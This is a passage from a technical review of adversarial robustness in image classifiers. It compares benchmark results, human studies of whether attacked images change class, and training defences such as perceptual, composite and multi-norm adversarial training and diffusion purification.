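In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined whether networks that score higher inside the ball also score higher outside it. They used 706 networks, taking 187 from RobustBench and other published work and training the rest themselves. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks trained at L∞ 8/255 on six unforeseen attacks: L∞ noise of 12/255, L2 noise of 0.5, ReColorAdv, StAdv, and PPGD and LPA, which both limit the LPIPS distance from the original image.

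The 2023 WideResNet by Wang, Pang and colleagues scored highest inside the ball, at 70.7%, and averaged 35.8% under the unforeseen attacks. A small network trained with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute scored 43.3% and 24.8%. The WideResNet therefore led by 27 points inside the ball and 11 points outside it.

The averages combine very different results for noise attacks and other attacks. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD scored 49.4% inside the ball. It averaged 45.5% under the two other noise attacks but only 19.1% under the remaining four.

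Li and colleagues measured the relationship across networks with R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to another score explains. It ranges from 0, when the line explains nothing, to 1, when all the networks lie exactly on the line. For noise of another size or norm, R² was above 0.7, and robust accuracy also predicted accuracy under ReColorAdv well. For StAdv and LPA, R² was close to 0. A network's place on the L∞ leaderboard therefore helps predict how well it handles slight recolouring, but barely helps predict how well it handles warping. Laidlaw and Feizi's results for individual networks are consistent with this.

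How much would perfect robustness inside the ball help? Li and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a robust accuracy of 100%:

predicted accuracy = slope × 100 + intercept

This gives an average unforeseen accuracy of 52% for CIFAR-10 networks trained under L∞, 35% for those trained under L2, and 52% for ImageNet networks. These are rough guesses, because the best CIFAR-10 network in the L∞ comparison scored 70.7%, so the line extends far past the data, and StAdv showed no clear trend to extend.

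The predictions also depend on which attacks are in the suite. The L2 networks were trained on perturbations with an L2 length of at most 0.5, but one of their unforeseen attacks was L∞ noise of 8/255, which can reach an L2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, more than three times the training limit. This helps explain why the L2 networks lost 42 points on average, while the L∞ networks lost 18.

Some networks do much better under unforeseen attacks than the trend predicts. One from 2020, by Pang and colleagues, ranked 70th inside the ball with 53.8%, yet averaged 46.2% under the unforeseen attacks, more than ten points above the network ranked first inside the ball. It used a different training method, so the trend reflects the methods people have mostly used and isn't a fixed limit. But Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on every network, and an attack designed for this one might lower its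 score.

### Average and worst-case scores

Suppose a classifier is 60%, 40% and 50% accurate under three attacks, for an average of 50%. An attacker who must use the same attack on every image can lower accuracy to 40%. An attacker who can try all three on each image can lower it at least that far, and possibly much further.

The three attacks fool the classifier on 40%, 60% and 50% of the images. If the second attack works on every image that the first or third works on, the classifier still gets 40% of the images right under all three. But the attacks may work on different images, and since their success rates add up to 150%, together they could cover the whole test set. Accuracy against an attacker who picks the best attack for each image may therefore be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and it can't be calculated from the average.

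UA2 is an average, so it has the same weakness. The robust ConvNeXt has a UA2 of 22.3% but an accuracy of only 2.5% under Kaleidoscope, so an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks would reduce its accuracy to 2.5% or less.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, report an average and a worst-case score side by side. They tested 16 defences on CIFAR-10 with nine types of attack, including noise, recolouring, warping and JPEG attacks. Each type had 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. For an attack P, the score is

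score(P) = 100 × (accuracy of the defence under P) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on P)

This adjusts for the difficulty of each attack. If the specially trained ResNet-18 reaches only 20% accuracy under some attack, a defence that reaches 10% scores 50. One leaderboard ranks the defences by their average score and the other by their lowest.

A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ changes together had the best average, 67.76. A network trained only on L2 changes of up to 0.5 came second with 65.44, although its training covered less than 3% of the attacks in the test. By this measure, robustness to one kind of noise carries over well to other attacks.

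The best worst-case score among the 16 defences was 3.30. Reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so even this defence must have been at most 3.3% accurate under at least one attack. A program that answered "cat" for every picture would be right 10% of the time under every attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10, higher than that of any of the defences.

A defence can have a low worst-case score without being weak in general, since one failure among 180 attacks is enough to produce it. The score can still overstate robustness, because it is based on a single attack used for the whole test set. An attacker who chose the attack separately for each image could reduce accuracy further.

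Warping was the hardest kind of attack to resist. The best defence averaged 38.48 against Elastic and 50.35 against StAdv.

Dai and colleagues also trained networks to see what affects the two scores. For networks trained at L∞ 8/255, longer training raised the average score, while the worst-case score fell quickly during the first 50 epochs and then stayed low. An untrained network is right about 10% of the time, the same as random guessing, whatever the attacker does. Training makes it accurate in most conditions but also more vulnerable to the strongest unforeseen attack.

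Adding a million synthetic images also raised the average but did not significantly change the worst case. Larger networks have helped to raise scores inside the ball, but here ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally beat ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on both measures.

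## When an attack succeeds, has the classifier failed or has the image changed class?

If someone repaints a 3 until everyone reads it as a 5, a classifier that answers "5" is right. A test that keeps the label "3" counts this answer as an error and counts "3" as correct, even though a classifier that answers "3" has missed the change. Accuracy under attack is therefore informative only if the attacked images are valid, meaning that people still recognise the original class. Some images are invalid even inside the ε-ball. In the only study of this at the usual CIFAR-10 limit, invalid images made up a little over a quarter of a leading network's failures. For most semantic attacks, nobody has measured the share of failures that come from invalid images.

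### Small changes that alter the class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of error. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer and O(x) for the label people give. For an altered image x′ within distance ε of x, the errors are

sensitivity-based: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x)

invariance-based: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x)

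Ordinary adversarial examples are sensitivity-based, meaning that the classifier changes its answer even though the image's class has stayed the same. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the image has changed class but the classifier keeps its old answer. Tests of robust accuracy miss this second kind because they check only whether the answer changes, and assume that every image in the ball of allowed perturbations keeps its original label.

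An image can change class while staying within an L2 limit, because L2 distance doesn't measure changes in meaning. In one example, replacing the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but no L2 limit separates the two. A limit below 19 excludes the harmless noise, and a limit of 19 or more requires the classifier to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

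A better distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by giving it the label of the nearest labelled image. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

The experiments used handwritten digits, the only images for which training had produced strong robustness to large changes. For each test digit, a program took digits of other classes from the dataset, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. One version of the attack limited how many pixels could change. It grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and copied only some of them, so a few strokes might turn an 8 into a 3. Another let every pixel value change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from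 0 to 1. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Digits that changed class (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Few pixels changed (26 on average when successful) | 55 |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21 |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26 |
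| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37 |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88 |

A classifier that never changes its answer within an L∞ distance of 0.4 must therefore be wrong about many images. One certified defence provably keeps the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of that size. On the 100 automated images at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the raters' only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its label matched theirs 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

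Robust training seems to make these errors more common. On the automated images that changed class at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at that limit, never did. The percentages fit a set of just 21 images, so the counts are probably 7 and 0. That is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ordinary network also failed to give the new label on two thirds of the images, so robust training is not the only cause.

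Tramèr and colleagues found further support when they compared networks trained at limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often a network agreed with people on images that had changed class. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. A network trained at 0.2 also did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more, beyond its training limit.

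Tramèr and colleagues use a toy problem to explain how a network can ignore such changes and still do well on normal test digits. One feature of the input is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true class. A second feature is +1 or −1. In general, its sign is almost unrelated to the class, but in a tidied-up dataset it nearly always matches the class. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on this dataset and withstands any L∞ change of up to 0.99. Yet a change of slightly more than 0.5 to the first feature alters the true class without affecting the classifier's answer. In the digit dataset, the number of bright pixels may be a feature of the second kind, because it helps to identify an 8 and survives noise of 0.4 but does not determine whether a digit is an 8.

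Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but the networks trained at large limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

The limits in these experiments are at least ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L∞ changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Even these changes are two to three times the usual limit.

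### Invalid images at the standard limit

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 named the class of each attacked image and recorded whether their confidence was low or higher. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too.

On average, the people named about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 named 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, and each person's dropped by at least 21%.

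An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same "mistake" as the network, so the attack had apparently drawn a convincing object of another class. The others no longer showed anything clear. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to

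7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

Counting all 727 invalid images as correct answers would raise accuracy only to 80.98%. The network still got 1,902 valid images wrong, or 19% of the test set. Invalid images therefore explain a substantial part of the network's failures, but most are real errors.

The exact number is uncertain. Three colleagues who know the dataset are not a representative sample, and Bartoldson et al. put some of the images into a public quiz to collect more answers. Their rule is also lenient, because one confident person can make an image valid even if the other three raters disagree. A majority rule would probably reject more images. On the other hand, CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack.

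The study also examined only the network's failures, so its correction could only raise the score. Some of the 7,371 images that the network got "right" may also have changed class, which would make them invariance-based errors, but nobody has checked.

Other researchers can't delete the same 727 images from the test set, because an attack on a different network produces different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding that people are more easily misled by images made against robust networks. If that holds generally, the share of invalid images will grow as networks become more robust. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in adversarial training also produce invalid images. If so, training would teach a network to keep the old label on a picture that shows something else, which is the problem Tramèr and colleagues found with digits.

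### Do semantic attacks preserve the class?

Semantic attacks make much larger changes, so the original label is less certain to still be correct. Some classes also depend on the property that the attack alters. A truck is still a truck in any colour, but a lizard recoloured red may no longer belong in ImageNet's "green lizard" class.

If an attack lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, class changes can explain the whole drop only if at least 30 in every 100 test images changed class. The hue attack by Hosseini and Poovendran lowered a robust CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%. For class changes to explain that whole drop, about 79 in every 100 pictures of vehicles and animals would have to become something else when their colours shift. That is hard to believe, even though nobody asked raters to check.

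Kollovieh and colleagues used human labels to study this question for ScoreAG, a diffusion attack that can alter an existing photograph or generate a misleading picture from scratch. Sixty people labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of each of four kinds, and could also answer "Other / I don't know". The table compares their majority answers with an ordinary network's.

| Images | Network correct (%) | People correct (%) |
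|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 98 | 100 |
| Altered photographs | 2 | 94 |
| Generated without an attack | 94 | 94 |
| Generated with an attack | 0 | 70 |

Almost all the altered photographs kept their class, but nearly a third of the attacked generated images did not show their intended class. With 50 images per row, the true share of images showing the right class could be about 84% to 98% for the altered photographs and about 56% to 81% for the generated ones.

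Kollovieh and colleagues also attacked robust networks. A large 2023 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues was 41.52% accurate under ScoreAG, compared with 71.42% under a targeted version of Auto-PGD at 8/255. Invalid images could explain that gap only if about 30 in every 100 images had changed class, five times the rate in the human study, so the network likely has a real weakness. However, the raters in that study saw only images made to fool an ordinary network. ScoreAG raises its strength when an attempt fails, so the images that fooled the robust network may be less recognisable.

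This is less of a problem for the suite by Kaufmann and colleagues, which applies a fixed limit whichever network is attacked. Four raters labelled each image. Their majority answer was right for 95.4% of clean images and at least 90% under seven of the eight attacks, but for only 80.2% under Glitch, which greys the picture and shifts its colour channels. The raters called 16% of the Glitch images corrupted or ambiguous. Invalid images could therefore explain about 15 points of a network's drop under Glitch, but the L∞-trained ResNet-50 dropped by 40, from 54.5% to 14.4%.

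The true share of invalid images may be somewhat higher than these answers suggest. Raters were told that one of the listed labels was present, and were asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. People who have to choose from a list can often guess an object they wouldn't have named unprompted.

### Substitutes for asking people

Many studies do not have people name the class of the altered images. In a literature review, Fazlija and colleagues found that some papers, including the hue attack paper, include no check of the images at all, and that others, including the AdvDiffuser paper, rely on automated measures. Common ones are LPIPS, FID and SSIM (structural similarity). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of matching patches in two images.

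FID, SSIM and LPIPS don't measure whether the class has changed. FID compares collections of images, so it cannot assess a single one, and a set of realistic dogs could score well even if every image was supposed to show a cat. SSIM and LPIPS measure how different two images are, but a large difference need not change the class. In the comparison by Kollovieh and colleagues, the composite attack of Hsiung and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images about 350 times as much as ScoreAG did, as measured by LPIPS. The difference is probably so large because the composite attack can rotate an image and change its hue freely, but most people would still recognise a truck that had been tilted and turned purple.

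The measures also poorly predict whether an image looks altered to people. Fazlija and colleagues ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, then asked 346 people to judge the results. DiffAttack and ACA are diffusion attacks that alter the compressed description from which the diffusion model generates an image. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The table gives the difference between the average ratings of real and attacked images, so a larger number means a more visible attack. The last column gives a measure closely related to FID, where a lower number is supposed to mean more realistic images.

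| Attack | Success rate (%) | Difference in rating | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned similarity | 8.1 | 1.11 | 1,865 |
| ACA | 42.8 | 1.87 | 793 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 14.2 | 1.98 | 1,329 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | 2.39 | 696 |
| Colourising network | 30.8 | 2.59 | 548 |
| NCF (realistic recolouring) | 92.2 | 2.72 | 147 |

No attack came close to the difference of 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues would accept as imperceptible. The Fréchet distance ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order, with the most visible one first. This may be partly because the sets of images differed greatly in size. The distance tends to be higher for small sets, and the learned-similarity attack produced only about 240 images. But 15 measures that compare individual images, including SSIM and LPIPS, did little better. The best of them had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings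 for the hue attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 for the others.

The ratings of how real the images looked do not establish whether each image still shows the same object. NCF's garish recolouring may leave every object recognisable. If so, its 92.2% success rate reflects a serious failure of the network. ACA's images looked more real, but they are new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form, so its success rate is more doubtful as evidence that the network failed.

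The same goes for the ImageNet study by Zhang and colleagues, in which people only had to pick out the altered photograph. It measures how hard the learned-similarity attack is to notice, but not whether the altered photographs still belong to their original class.

Human studies are scarce partly because they are expensive. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study like theirs costs about £215 per attack. They also tried GPT-4o, which would cost about five dollars. It flagged around nine in ten altered images for four of the six attacks, but only 29% for the learned-similarity attack.

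A more direct remedy is to have people inspect the successful attacks and remove any image that changed class, as Dunn and colleagues did for their GAN attack. This keeps invalid images out of the count of failures, but inspecting only the successes still misses invariance-based errors.

### Other obstacles to a fair comparison

When an attack generates its images from scratch, some errors would occur even without the attack, because the generator may draw the wrong object or the classifier may misread generated images in general. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) therefore first tests the classifier on unattacked digits from a diffusion model. The classifier gave 99.5% of them the intended label, though only 98% of the sevens. In the study by Kollovieh and colleagues, the figure for unattacked CIFAR-10 images was 94%, which is the baseline for measuring the effect of an attack on generated images.

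Keeping only the images that appear to fool the classifier increases the share that show the wrong object. Suppose a generator draws the wrong object in 6 of 100 pictures, and the classifier disagrees with the intended label on 10, including those 6. Then 60% of the apparent failures are the generator's mistakes.

Attacks also have no common unit of size. In the CIFAR-10 version of their suite, Kaufmann and colleagues set the medium strength at 100 for an attack that twists the picture into whirlpools and at 0.3 for one that blurs it. The two numbers limit different settings, so we can't compare them to learn which attack changes a picture more. If one attack lowers accuracy more than the other, that may only be because its limit is looser.

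The digit experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by aiming for the same share of recognisable images from every attack. Five people named the class of the attacked digits, and the share they recognised ranged from 88.4% for PGD to 92.6% for the learned-similarity attack. The latter's higher success rate therefore did not come from making more digits unrecognisable. Such rates are comparable only within one study. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) makes this point about altered text, where the share of examples that keep their label depends on the instructions, the raters and the dataset. It recommends applying the same check to every attack in a comparison.

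The people who invent an attack usually choose its settings. Kollovieh and colleagues say they chose the settings for their human study to produce strong attacks well outside the usual ball. Other settings could have given a different balance between fooling the network and preserving the class. Fazlija and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, but their colour changes were more conspicuous than those in the papers' pictures. They suggest that the published pictures may have been the best examples, or that an attack has to make bigger changes to fool a robust network. If the second explanation is right, a human study of images that fool an ordinary network is weak evidence about images that fool a robust one.

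### When a drop is good evidence

The most convincing test would show people attacked images, including some that fooled the classifier and some that did not, and ask them to name the class of each without seeing the original. The same people would label unattacked images, including generated ones if the attack uses a generator. The researchers would fix the attack's settings in advance and grade the classifier against the labels people gave. No published test of a semantic attack on a leading robust classifier appears to meet all these conditions.

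A large drop can be good evidence without them. AdvDiffuser lowered one robust ImageNet network's accuracy to 0.5%, compared with 38.1% under attacks inside the usual ball. For changes of class to explain that gap, at least 37 in every 100 images would have to have changed class, but the attack uses a mask that is meant to keep the main object close to the original photograph. A quick look at a hundred of the images would probably show whether that many had changed.

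Small differences in robust accuracy need much more care. Invalid images changed the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network by nearly six points at the standard limit, while the two best CIFAR-10 networks differ by only 1.3 points. Unless someone checks the attacked images for both networks, a gap that small could come from differences in how often the attack changed an image's class.

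## Can training against more kinds of change close the gap?

Adding more kinds of change to adversarial training narrows the gap but does not close it. The gains are largest against the changes used in training and much smaller against others, and the added training often lowers accuracy on clean images or under ordinary L∞ noise. In one comparison on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best of these methods correctly classified 29.5% of images altered by unforeseen attacks, compared with 25.0% for a network trained only on L2 noise.

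### Training on composite attacks

The most direct approach is to include semantic attacks in training. Hsiung and colleagues do this with their composite attack, which combines five semantic changes with L∞ noise, and call the method generalised adversarial training (GAT). For each batch of images, the training program chooses an order for the six changes, either at random or with the attack's scheduling method. It applies all six, with seven gradient steps for each, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. This takes 42 attack steps per image, compared with ten in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that already resisted L∞ noise.

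The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50s trained with GAT and with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 network learned the order of the changes during training, and the ImageNet network used random orders.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Mądry | CIFAR-10, GAT | ImageNet, Mądry | ImageNet, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 82.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| L∞ noise, AutoAttack | 49.2 | 41.9 | 28.9 | 20.9 |
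| All five semantic changes | 21.3 | 66.6 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| All five plus L∞ noise | 3.7 | 21.8 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

GAT more than triples accuracy under the five semantic changes but lowers accuracy under L∞ noise by seven or eight points. Much of the gain does not require searching for the worst change. As a control, Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to the CIFAR-10 training images and then ran ordinary adversarial training on them, starting from a TRADES network. This raised accuracy under the five changes from 8.1% to 47.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from GAT, which reached 67.8% on the same architecture.

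On ImageNet, the benefit also depends heavily on whether the attack changes hue. When the attack changed only the hue and then added noise, it made the Mądry network misclassify 72.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 60.9% for the GAT network. When the attack changed the contrast instead, the rates were 58.2% for the Mądry network and 64.2% for the GAT network. The GAT network also did worse than the Mądry network when the first change was to saturation or brightness.

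All these tests used the same six changes as the training, within the same limits. The 66.6% is therefore robust accuracy under a wider threat model, and we can't infer from it how the network would handle warping or snow.

### A learned perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid listing the changes one by one. They wanted to train on every change that people would not notice, and used the LPIPS distance as a substitute for human perception. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal values for the two pictures:

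d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

φ(x) = [ ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) ]

Layer l produces a grid of w_l by h_l positions, with a list of numbers at each position. The hat on g means that each list is rescaled to length 1. Joined into one long list, the layer's w_l × h_l lists have length √(w_l h_l). Dividing by this number makes the length 1 for every layer, so large layers don't count for more than small ones.

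The attacker may use any image within distance ε of the original. The set of such images has a complicated shape, which makes it hard to project an image back into it after each step, as PGD does in an ordinary ball. The strongest attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, LPA (Lagrangian Perceptual Attack), uses a penalty instead. It looks for the image x̃ that maximises

(highest wrong score − correct score) − λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

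The penalty is zero within the permitted distance and grows steadily beyond it. The attack adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, until it finds an image within that distance that the classifier mislabels. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains the classifier on images produced by a faster version of this attack.

On a 100-class part of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood L∞ noise, L2 noise, JPEG changes, StAdv warping and recolouring, each applied separately. PAT scored 32.5%, L2 training 12.3% and L∞ training 0.5%. PAT did not train on any of the five attacks, but they were not entirely new to it. In Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of the attacks, LPA succeeded on nearly all the test images where L2 noise or warping did. Dai and colleagues, who derived the variation bound, object that the perceptual attack contains a large part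 of the attacks in the test.

PAT also leaves a network weak against LPA, the attack it was designed to resist. Dai and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network trained with PAT at a perceptual limit of 1. It was 71.6% accurate on clean images but only 9.8% accurate under LPA at a limit of 0.5.

The method depends on LPIPS matching human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people how visible seven kinds of attack were, and found that LPIPS agreed well with their answers. Fazlija and colleagues later found only a weak relationship between LPIPS and human judgements for colour and diffusion attacks on a robust network. Those attacks were easy to see, so LPIPS may work better for changes that people barely notice than for large ones.

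### Penalising variation in the features

Dai and colleagues' variation regularisation, which follows from their bound, adds a penalty to the adversarial loss. The penalty grows with the distance that the features h can move within the permitted changes S(x):

worst loss in S(x) + λ × max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

To compute the penalty, the training program starts with two copies of the picture and uses PGD to push their features as far apart as possible while keeping both copies within the limit. This adds a second search to every training step.

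On CIFAR-10, the penalty modestly improved accuracy against larger noise in most tests, and improved it more against warping. For a ResNet-18 trained on L2 noise of up to 0.5, accuracy under L2 noise of up to 1 rose from 34.72% to 40.74%. Accuracy against an attacker who could use either the training noise or StAdv rose from 0.76% to 34.40%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.49% to 85.21%. For a ResNet-18 trained on L∞ noise, accuracy against an attacker who could use either that noise or StAdv rose from 4.38% to 18.62%, but clean accuracy fell by ten points.

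Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to PAT. With a perceptual limit of 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% against an attacker who could choose among L∞ noise, L2 noise, warping and recolouring, but lowered accuracy under L∞ noise alone from 38.8% to 31.4%. With a limit of 1, PAT already scored 27.8% against the four attacks, and the penalty added only one point.

Kaufmann and colleagues independently tested both methods. They trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and measured UA2, the average accuracy under the eight attacks in their suite.

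| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞ noise | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2 noise | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

The main text of their paper gives 22.6% as the best score from training on Lp noise, which would make PAT's gain 3.6 points. But the detailed results list an L2-trained network at 25.0%, which reduces the gain to 1.2 points, although PAT also has higher clean accuracy than that network. Variation regularisation then raises UA2 by 3.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

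### Training on AdvDiffuser images

Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from AdvDiffuser, their diffusion attack. They trained one on altered photographs and another on misleading pictures that the diffusion model generated from scratch. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of a network trained on L2 noise.

| Attack | Altered photographs | Pictures from scratch | L2 noise |
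|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 61.2 | 90.2 |
| L∞ noise, 8/255 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 33.4 |
| L2 noise, 1 | 7.8 | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| JPEG | 3.0 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Recolouring | 39.0 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| LPA | 35.6 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| StAdv warping | 1.5 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that AdvDiffuser training gives some robustness against every attack in the table. But for the first network, nearly all the improvement over L2 training is against LPA. AdvDiffuser training does much worse than L2 training under both kinds of noise, slightly worse under JPEG changes, and about the same under recolouring and warping.

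The 35.6% accuracy under LPA also needs checking. The PAT network that Dai and colleagues list scored only 9.8%, even though it had trained on a version of LPA. The two tests may have used different limits. Still, it is odd that the network did so well against LPA when it failed on 92% of images under L2 noise, because Laidlaw and colleagues found LPA to be by far the strongest attack they tried at a given level of visibility. Masked gradients could produce this pattern, and an attack that does not use gradients would help rule them out.

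The second network is more evenly robust but gets nearly four in ten clean images wrong. Some of its training images may have had the wrong label. When Kollovieh and colleagues generated attacked images from scratch with a different diffusion attack, people saw the intended class in only 70% of them.

### Training on several norms at once

Researchers who study the drawbacks of combining threat models have looked most closely at L1, L2 and L∞ noise. They usually aim for high union accuracy, the share of images a classifier gets right under all three kinds of noise.

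*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines the three norms in a single attack. At each step, the attack tries the steepest move under each norm and keeps the one that increases the classifier's loss the most. Training on this attack raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47.0%, from 40.6% for earlier methods. *RAMP* (2024) notes that such training takes a lot of computation because it runs several attacks on every image. Methods that skip some of the attacks need less computation but do no better on union accuracy, because they do not always train on the strongest attack.

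*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that some conflict between kinds of robustness is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of one strong value and 100 faint ones. In class A the strong value is 1 and each faint value is 0.1, and in class B all the signs are reversed.

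- An L∞ attacker may change every value by up to 0.2. This is enough to reverse all the faint values but not the strong one, so a classifier that looks only at the strong value is always right.
- An L1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. This is enough to reverse the strong value, but it can lower the sum of the faint ones only from 10 to 8, so a classifier that looks only at their sum is always right.

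Suppose the attacker can use either method. Starting from class A, the L1 attack can change the strong value to −1 and leave the faint values at 0.1. Starting from class B, the L∞ attack can raise the faint values from −0.1 to 0.1 and leave the strong value at −1. The results are identical, so any classifier must give them the same label and get one wrong. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy against this attacker can't exceed 50%.

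Real images don't necessarily force this conflict, but Tramèr and Boneh saw similar conflicts in their experiments. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, networks trained on several attacks did worse against each one than networks trained on that attack alone. On digits, training on all three norms gave only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. Attacks that blended two kinds of change lowered accuracy further. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) analyses the same conflict between L2 and L∞ for certified defences.

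Training on several norms can still help against attacks outside all of them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the Meta Noise Generator (MNG), a method that learns which noise to train on so that the classifier resists all three norms. It reached a UA2 of 51.1% on CIFAR-10, while an L∞-trained network in the same comparison reached 39.8%. They report a much larger gain in their main text, from 21.4%, but that baseline is a weaker L2-trained network.

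### More varied training images

The conflict between threat models is a reason to look for training methods that don't add another attack. Kaufmann and colleagues combined adversarial training with PixMix, which blends training photographs with fractals and other intricate images. The table gives their results for PixMix on CIFAR-10 and for several other networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
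|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞ 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞ 4/255 with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞ 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞ 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| L2 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| MNG | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| L∞ 4/255, 50 million synthetic images | 92.4 | 51.5 |
| L2 0.5, 50 million synthetic images | 95.2 | 51.2 |

PixMix does little alone, but it adds six to eight points to adversarial training and raises clean accuracy by two to three points. The last two rows suggest that gains of this size may not require special methods. Ordinary adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images matches MNG on UA2 and has higher clean accuracy. Nobody appears to have combined all three approaches. The rows come from separate experiments, so differences of a point or two mean little.

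### Removing the attack before classification

Diffusion purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean the picture before it is classified. A diffusion model adds enough random noise to drown out a small adversarial pattern, then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. The method does not require choosing an attack to train on, so it seems well suited to unforeseen attacks.

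Later tests have produced much lower scores than the early ones. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original paper on DiffPure, the best-known version, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but a later evaluation that controlled the randomness found 16.8%. Controlling the randomness makes the test demanding, because a real attacker would not usually know which noise the defence was about to draw. *ADBM* (2024) also considers the earlier tests inadequate, and reports 45.83% for DiffPure under its own attack. *FlowPure* (2025) compares several purifiers, including its own, against an attacker with full access to the gradients. Robust accuracy fell to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100, and the paper concludes that none of the purifiers is practical in that setting.

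Testing a purifier properly takes a lot of computation, because the attack must follow gradients through many denoising steps. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one successful attack took two days on two high-end processors. *NADD* (2026) therefore reports robust accuracy on only 512 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way.

Purification should also help less against semantic attacks than against noise. A denoiser makes pictures more realistic, but a tilted or recoloured truck already looks realistic. AdvDiffuser's images have also passed through a diffusion model many times before they reach the purifier.

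Many recent defences claim robustness to unseen attacks, but the term often covers very little:

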